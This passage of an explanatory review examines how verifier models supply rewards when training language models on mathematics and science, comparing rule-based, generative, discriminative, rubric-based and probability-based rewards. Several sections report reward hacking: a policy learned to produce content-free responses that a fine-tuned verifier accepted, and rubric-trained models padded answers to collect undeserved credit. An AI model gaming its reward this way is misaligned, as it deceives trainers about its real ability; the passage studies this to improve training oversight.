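| Rules and General-Verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rules and the team's fine-tuned verifier | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

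The untrained verifier was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a general reasoning model that had not been fine-tuned for verification. Adding it raised the average score from 55.0 to 57.3 and made training take about 26% longer. The largest gain was on the 2024 AIME, from 15.3% to 20.4%, while GSM8K and OlympiadBench hardly changed. The mathematics scores come from the best checkpoint of a single run per setting, so a difference of one or two points is weak evidence by itself. Chance is a less likely explanation because the same improvement appeared on a second dataset, with General-Verifier as the added model.

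Training with rules alone as the reward also worked reasonably well, even on WebInstruct-Verified, where the rules rejected more than half the correct answers. This fits the theory, since a verifier that accepts almost no wrong answers has a J well above 0 even with a recall of only 47%.

### How a more accurate verifier gave a worse result

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about 20,000 of its own verdicts that agreed with GPT-4o's. On mathematics answers that math-verify had rejected, this raised its precision from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%, so it should have been a better source of rewards than the untrained model.

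Training on DeepScaleR looked normal for about 450 steps, but then the reward rose sharply. The policy model had learned to write responses without any real content, which the verifier marked as matching the reference. The team also used GPT-4o to grade responses to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. GPT-4o's scores did not rise with the reward, and they later fell steeply, as did the benchmark scores. This failure is more basic than accepting a confident wrong answer, because the responses did not offer a plausible answer at all.

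The score of 55.6 in the table comes from the best checkpoint, not the last one, so it understates the damage. On Skywork-OR1, the reward and GPT-4o's scores diverged after about 400 steps.

Checking with rules first gave no protection against the language model's false accepts, because a hybrid verifier accepts every answer that either the rules or the model accepts. The hybrid reduces only false rejects.

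The untrained verifier had a similar weakness. In a separate test, the team gave verifiers 13 kinds of deliberately misleading non-answers to 471 questions. The untrained verifier accepted 12.3% of them on average, and the fine-tuned one accepted 18.8%. Only the fine-tuned verifier failed in training, and Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy model was not strong enough to find the untrained verifier's weaknesses. Luck may also have played a part, because training can't reinforce this kind of response until the policy has written one.

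Larger general-purpose models did better on this test, and Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 1.2% of the non-answers. But a mathematics-specialized model of the same size accepted 12.0%, so size alone does not prevent these errors.

### The run with a discriminative verifier

Two of the discriminative xVerify models did best on the misleading answers. The 3-billion-parameter version accepted 0.4% of them and the 0.5-billion-parameter version accepted 0.1%. Huang and colleagues trained another policy on DeepScaleR with the 3-billion-parameter version in the hybrid verifier. At every checkpoint they report, the average reward was within 0.004 of GPT-4o's score. At the last checkpoint, step 550, the reward was 0.5555 and GPT-4o's score was 0.5527. The policy scored 21.7% on the 2024 AIME, slightly higher than the policies from the other DeepScaleR runs.

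The team's main explanation is that a misleading answer can influence the text a generative verifier writes before its verdict. This is plausible, and the 0.5-billion-parameter model's result suggests that xVerify's advantage doesn't come from size. But xVerify also had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of written reasoning. A better test would train the same model on the same examples with and without written reasoning, then use each version as the reward.

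The small gap is good evidence that the policy did not exploit xVerify during those 550 steps. It is weaker evidence that xVerify's individual verdicts were right, because the gap compares averages. If a verifier wrongly accepted 3% of answers and wrongly rejected another 3%, the gap would be zero. Wrong acceptances could therefore hide a steady bias against unfamiliar correct answers. The bias could also go undetected if GPT-4o had it too.

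### The science run

On WebInstruct-Verified, the fine-tuned verifier failed sooner. Its reward diverged from GPT-4o's score after about 200 steps, and the gap grew to roughly 0.2. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond stopped improving and then declined. The reported score of 35.9% is slightly below the model's score before training.

GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so the four scores in the table correspond to 72, 82, 89 and 71 correct answers. The run with General-Verifier got seven more questions right than the run with rules alone, which could easily be chance. It got 18 more right than the run with the fine-tuned verifier, where the separation from GPT-4o's scores also shows that something went wrong.

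The comparison between the two verifiers is uneven because Huang and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on answers to 1,000 mathematics questions and then used it on science, while Ma and colleagues had trained General-Verifier on answers to WebInstruct questions. The result shows that reward hacking can happen on science questions, but not that science makes it more likely.

General-Verifier did well here, but training with it made a model worse on the expressions in the Principia comparison. The difference may come from the kind of answer, since the WebInstruct answers are short. A verifier that works on one science training set may therefore fail on another.

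### Recovering correct answers that the rules rejected

The fine-tuned verifier failed because it accepted too many wrong answers, but researchers originally added a language model because rules reject too many correct ones. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems from the Big-Math collection four times. Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker, rejected about 226,000 responses that had an answer in the required format.

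Two language models, Qwen2.5-72B and Grok 3 mini, then compared the rejected answers with the references and agreed that 87,000 answers, or 38.5% of those rejected, were correct. The paper's abstract wrongly presents the 38.5% as a share of all responses. The authors checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and agreed with the models on all but one. This check doesn't show how many correct answers the models missed, and the true share could be higher because an answer counted only if both models accepted it.

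The most common cause of these rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then notation, such as writing a range as an interval instead of an inequality. Rules therefore favor conventional phrasing, in that they reject many correct answers written in an unexpected way. This doesn't show that language models have the same bias, since language models recovered the rejected answers.

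When Xu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 5,000 hard problems, the rule-based verifier wrongly rejected about 20% of the sampled responses at each step. Early in training, it accepted no response for about half the problems in a batch, while the language-model verifiers accepted none for about 35%. With rule-based rewards, GRPO therefore gave no training signal on about 15% of the problems even though the policy had solved each of them at least once. These are the most valuable problems to learn from, because the policy can solve them but seldom does.

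Xu and colleagues then trained TinyV, a discriminative verifier with 1.5 billion parameters, to recheck answers that the rules reject. Unlike in Cai and colleagues' experiments, TinyV receives the reference here, along with the problem and the candidate answer. The next table compares policies trained with Prime Verifier alone and with TinyV added.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B: rules | Qwen2.5-7B: with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: rules | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: with TinyV |
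|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6 | 68.7 | 62.7 | 69.1 |
| MATH | 72.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 | 80.8 |
| AMC | 44.6 | 43.4 | 48.2 | 53.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 31.7 | 32.4 | 38.0 | 37.0 |

Most of TinyV's gain comes from HardVerify-Math, the team's own set of 250 problems whose answers are hard to check with rules. Without that set, TinyV's average advantage is 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second.

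The scores on these benchmarks may understate TinyV's benefit. A language model graded HardVerify-Math, but rules graded the other three. If TinyV let a policy keep writing correct answers in formats that the rules miss, those answers were marked wrong on those three. On the other hand, the team chose training problems on which the rules were known to reject correct answers, so the gain on an ordinary training set would probably be smaller.

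TinyV added only about 6% to the cost of training. The paper reports no reward hacking but, unlike Huang and colleagues' study, doesn't focus on looking for it.

### Rewards from a list of criteria

Open-ended science questions need a different kind of reward because one short reference can't represent every good explanation. Some developers use a rubric, a list of criteria for a particular question. The verifier checks whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

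A rubric for the question of why a buffer resists changes in pH might give 5 points for naming both a weak acid and its conjugate base, 3 for explaining that the base takes up added acid, and 2 for stating that the pH still changes slightly. A response that met only the first and third criteria would earn 7/10. The verifier still has to compare free text with a written standard, but it has no reference answer to match, so results from rubrics apply only indirectly to reference-matching verifiers.

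In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI studied how the verifier's strength affects this kind of training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 19,800 science questions, once with the weak verifier GPT-4o-mini supplying the reward and once with the much stronger GPT-OSS-120B. They also ran a parallel experiment in medicine.

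A panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded responses to 300 test questions against the same rubrics. On responses from before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 76% of the science criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%. Most of GPT-4o-mini's errors were false accepts.

Every 25 steps, the team calculated the share of the training verifier's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, this share rose from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end three out of four new credits were probably undeserved. The training reward kept climbing, while the panel's scores improved much less and then leveled off. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 19% and 28%, and the training reward and the panel's scores rose together.

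These figures leave out criteria that the policy already met at the previous checkpoint, which are more likely to be sound, so they are not error rates for all credited criteria. More importantly, the share rose with the weak verifier but not with the strong one. Each setting had only one training run, but the medical runs showed the same pattern.

GPT-5.4 classified the undeserved credits in both subjects. In about a third, the response met only part of a criterion, for example by naming the weak acid but not its conjugate base. In another third, the verifier credited something that the response implied but never stated. In the rest, the response covered the right topic or a related idea but did not make the required claim. The strong verifier made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but only about one-seventh as many.

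These results support the claim that verifiers accept wrong answers, at least in the sense that they give credit to explanations that don't deserve it. They don't isolate the effect of a confident tone.

### When the rubric omits the mistake

Even a verifier that applies a rubric correctly can reward a worse explanation. If the buffer response added that every buffer keeps the pH at exactly 7, none of the three criteria would penalize the error.

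Mahmoud and colleagues asked strong models to judge, without the rubric, responses from before and after training. In the science run with GPT-OSS-120B, these judges preferred the trained model's response only 37.6% of the time. In the corresponding medical run, the judges preferred the trained model on 86% of questions with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78% without it. The trained model's medical answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer.

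The team's explanation is that about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while only about 9% depended on the absence of errors or other faults. A model can therefore gain more by adding material than by removing mistakes. The evidence is correlational, and retraining with different weights would be a better test. A reference-matching prompt that checked for the reference's key points but not for accuracy would have the same weakness.

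A rubric written from one solution, like a marking scheme, can also deny points to a solution that uses a different method. The panel's grades wouldn't reveal this problem, because the panel applies the same rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test for it.

One proposed way to detect trouble without a panel uses good responses that the policy model generates with the rubric in its prompt. It compares the probabilities the model assigns to those responses with and without the rubric. If the responses are almost as probable without the rubric, training has taught the model to follow it unprompted. In all four runs, this measure closely tracked the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). With GPT-4o-mini, the measure stopped improving partway through training, while the reward continued to rise.

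This doesn't contradict the proof that nobody can detect hacks from the verifier's record alone, because the method also uses the policy's interpretation of the rubric. But the method would not detect a criterion that is false or that the policy misinterprets.

### Rewarding the probability of the reference text

Some researchers avoid the verifier altogether. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, introduced a method called VeriFree. The policy model writes its reasoning z for a question x, and the training program then puts the reference answer a∗ where the policy's own answer would go. The reward is the probability that the policy gives to that text:

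r = π(a∗ | x, z)

VeriFree rewards the policy with the probability it assigns to the reference answer after its reasoning. If only one string is correct, this equals the average reward that a perfect verifier would give after the same reasoning. A policy with a 70% chance of writing the correct string would earn 1 from the verifier 70% of the time and 0 otherwise, whereas VeriFree gives it 0.7 directly. This removes some of the randomness from training. It also removes the need to run a second model as a verifier, which a meaningless answer could fool.

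The equality fails if a correct answer can take several forms. In the charcoal question, suppose the policy has written two different pieces of reasoning, with these invented chances for what comes next:

| | After reasoning A | After reasoning B |
|---|---|---|
| "11,460 years", as in the reference | 50% | 70% |
| The same answer in other words | 45% | 0% |
| A wrong answer | 5% | 30% |
| Average reward from a perfect verifier | 0.95 | 0.70 |
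| VeriFree reward | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Reasoning A is much more likely to lead to a correct answer, but VeriFree rewards B more. VeriFree would rank pieces of reasoning correctly if each led to the reference's wording in the same proportion of its correct answers. An unfamiliar derivation is more likely to break this condition, because it may leave the answer in a form such as 5,730 × log₂ 4 years. VeriFree would then reward it less than an equally reliable derivation that more often ends in the reference's wording.

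VeriFree's update has a second part, which trains the policy to write the reference text after its reasoning. This part's weight is the same probability that the policy assigns to the reference text, so it is strongest where the policy already favors the reference's wording. VeriFree can therefore narrow the range of wording the policy uses, even when it ranks the reasoning correctly.

Zhou and colleagues trained on about 61,000 questions from the data that Ma and colleagues collected. They kept only questions with reference answers shorter than seven tokens, which leaves little room for different wording. They compared VeriFree with rewards from General-Verifier on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in 14 subject areas:

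| Policy model | Before training | General-Verifier reward | VeriFree reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |

The two rewards gave similar results. With the largest model, VeriFree was ahead by 2.4 points in chemistry and 1.5 in physics, and level in biology. So a model trained with a reward tied to one wording can still learn to reach correct answers. But a multiple-choice test can't show whether the model has lost other ways of expressing or deriving them.

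Zhou and colleagues also tested whether more references would help. They trained the smallest model on a mathematics set with several equivalent correct answers to each problem, and it did slightly better than with one answer per problem. But the added answers came from another language model and had to pass math-verify. The test therefore left out correct answers that math-verify's rules can't recognize, which are the ones most likely to need an extra reference.

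### What DARL changed

RLPR, a related method from 2025, uses the average probability of the tokens in the reference, while VeriFree uses their product. If a three-token reference has token probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the product is 0.08 and the average is 0.63. One unexpected word therefore lowers the reward much less under RLPR, but the reward still depends only on the reference's wording.

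Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026; a different Huang from the Hong Kong study) argue in *DARL* that such methods make a model overfit to the reference. Their method gives a small bonus when the policy's own answer is slightly less probable than the reference. They assume that two answers probably mean the same thing if the same reasoning makes both likely.

With the default settings, the reward is 0.99 times RLPR's average probability for the reference, plus a bonus of 0.01 times the difference between that probability and the average probability of the policy's answer. The bonus applies only if the difference is at most a tenth of the reference's probability. If the reference is at 0.80 and the answer at 0.74, the difference of 0.06 is within the limit of 0.08, so the bonus is 0.0006 and the total reward is 0.7926. An answer at 0.70 gets no bonus because the difference of 0.10 exceeds the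 limit.

The bonus is tiny, but GRPO's normalization can magnify small differences when the rewards in a group are nearly equal. The bonus also does not depend on whether the answer is right, so a long answer with one wrong number could have nearly the same average probability as the reference and receive it.

The DARL team measured variety in two ways. The first was entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Entropy fell quickly at the start under both DARL and RLPR. It was higher under DARL in the middle of training, but later leveled off while RLPR's kept rising. The team interprets RLPR's late rise as excessive randomness. If that is right, higher entropy alone doesn't show healthy variety.

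For the second measure, DeepSeek-V3 reworded reference answers, and people confirmed that 2,000 sampled rewrites kept the meaning. The model trained with DARL gave both these rewrites and the original references a higher probability than the model trained with RLPR did. To show that DARL reduced the preference for the original wording, the team would need evidence that the rewrites gained more than the originals.

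The benchmark results have a similar difficulty. DARL averaged 9.5 points more than RLPR on seven tests of logic, programming and writing. With a bonus weight of zero, DARL's formula becomes the average-probability reward that the paper attributes to RLPR, so the two should score about the same. On three of the tests, the team also reports results for that version:

| Test | RLPR | DARL without the bonus | DARL |
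|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles in English | 31.9 | 42.4 | 43.9 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 59.1 | 67.7 | 73.2 |
| WritingBench | 67.5 | 67.5 | 70.9 |

DARL keeps about two-thirds of its average advantage on these tests without the bonus, so something else must explain that part, perhaps a difference in training or evaluation. The remaining 3.5 points may come from the bonus. But the average was 62.6 with a bonus weight of 0.01, 60.2 with 0.05 and 61.3 with 0.10, which suggests that part of the difference is variation between runs. Two unrelated models also have identical scores on five of the seven tests in the main results, which looks like a copying error.

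For science, DARL raised the GPQA score from 37.6% to 39.4% with a Qwen policy and from 36.5% to 36.9% with a Llama policy. DARL is a reasonable response to a real weakness in probability-based rewards, but its results are weak evidence of how much variety those rewards remove.

### Variety of wording and variety of method

Neither of DARL's measures counts different methods. The rewritten references differ only in wording. Entropy reflects any variation in tokens, so it can be high for a model that always uses the same derivation but phrases it in many ways.

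In the ramp problem, a model that varies only its wording might always use energy conservation but write the result as √(2gh), (2gh)^½ or "the square root of 2gh". A model that varies only its method might use forces half the time and energy conservation the other half, but always write √(2gh). A verifier that reads only the final answer can reduce the variety in wording by rejecting some of the forms, but it gives both methods the same reward because they end in the same text.

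Even with a perfect verifier, GRPO can still crowd out a rarer method, as the three-answer example showed. So if answers are less varied after training, the reference isn't necessarily the cause.

TinyV's results suggest that accepting more forms of an answer helps with problems whose answers are awkward to write. They don't show whether the policy kept a wider range of forms after training, because Xu and colleagues measured accuracy instead. None of the five studies sorted correct solutions by method before and after training.

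### How far the results apply to larger models and unfamiliar answers

The policy models in these runs had between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters, and most had 7 or 8 billion. A stronger policy might write fewer wrong answers, but it might also be better at finding a verifier's weaknesses. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the GPT-4o-mini medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. At all three sizes, the share of new credits that were undeserved began near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Larger policies in this range still had the problem, though it was not clearly worse. A frontier model trained for much longer could behave differently.

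Every study of verifier errors also relied on language models to judge when the verifier was wrong. Huang and colleagues tested their judge, GPT-4o, most directly, and its labels agreed closely with those of two people on 1,000 answers. On the 200 answers from WebInstruct-Verified, Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) was 0.91. But the labels show whether an answer matches the reference, not whether it is true, and they cover ordinary responses rather than the strange ones that appear late in training.

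A second language model is good at catching a weakness in the training verifier that it doesn't share, such as crediting a response without content, but much worse at catching a preference that both models have. If the training verifier and GPT-4o both rejected the specialist's answer of 11,136 years for the charcoal, their scores would agree even as training eliminated that answer.

The science benchmarks would not show the loss either, because GPQA and MMLU-Pro are both multiple choice. None of the five studies took a set of unfamiliar science answers that specialists had confirmed were correct and tracked how often the verifier accepted them or how often the policy wrote them during training.
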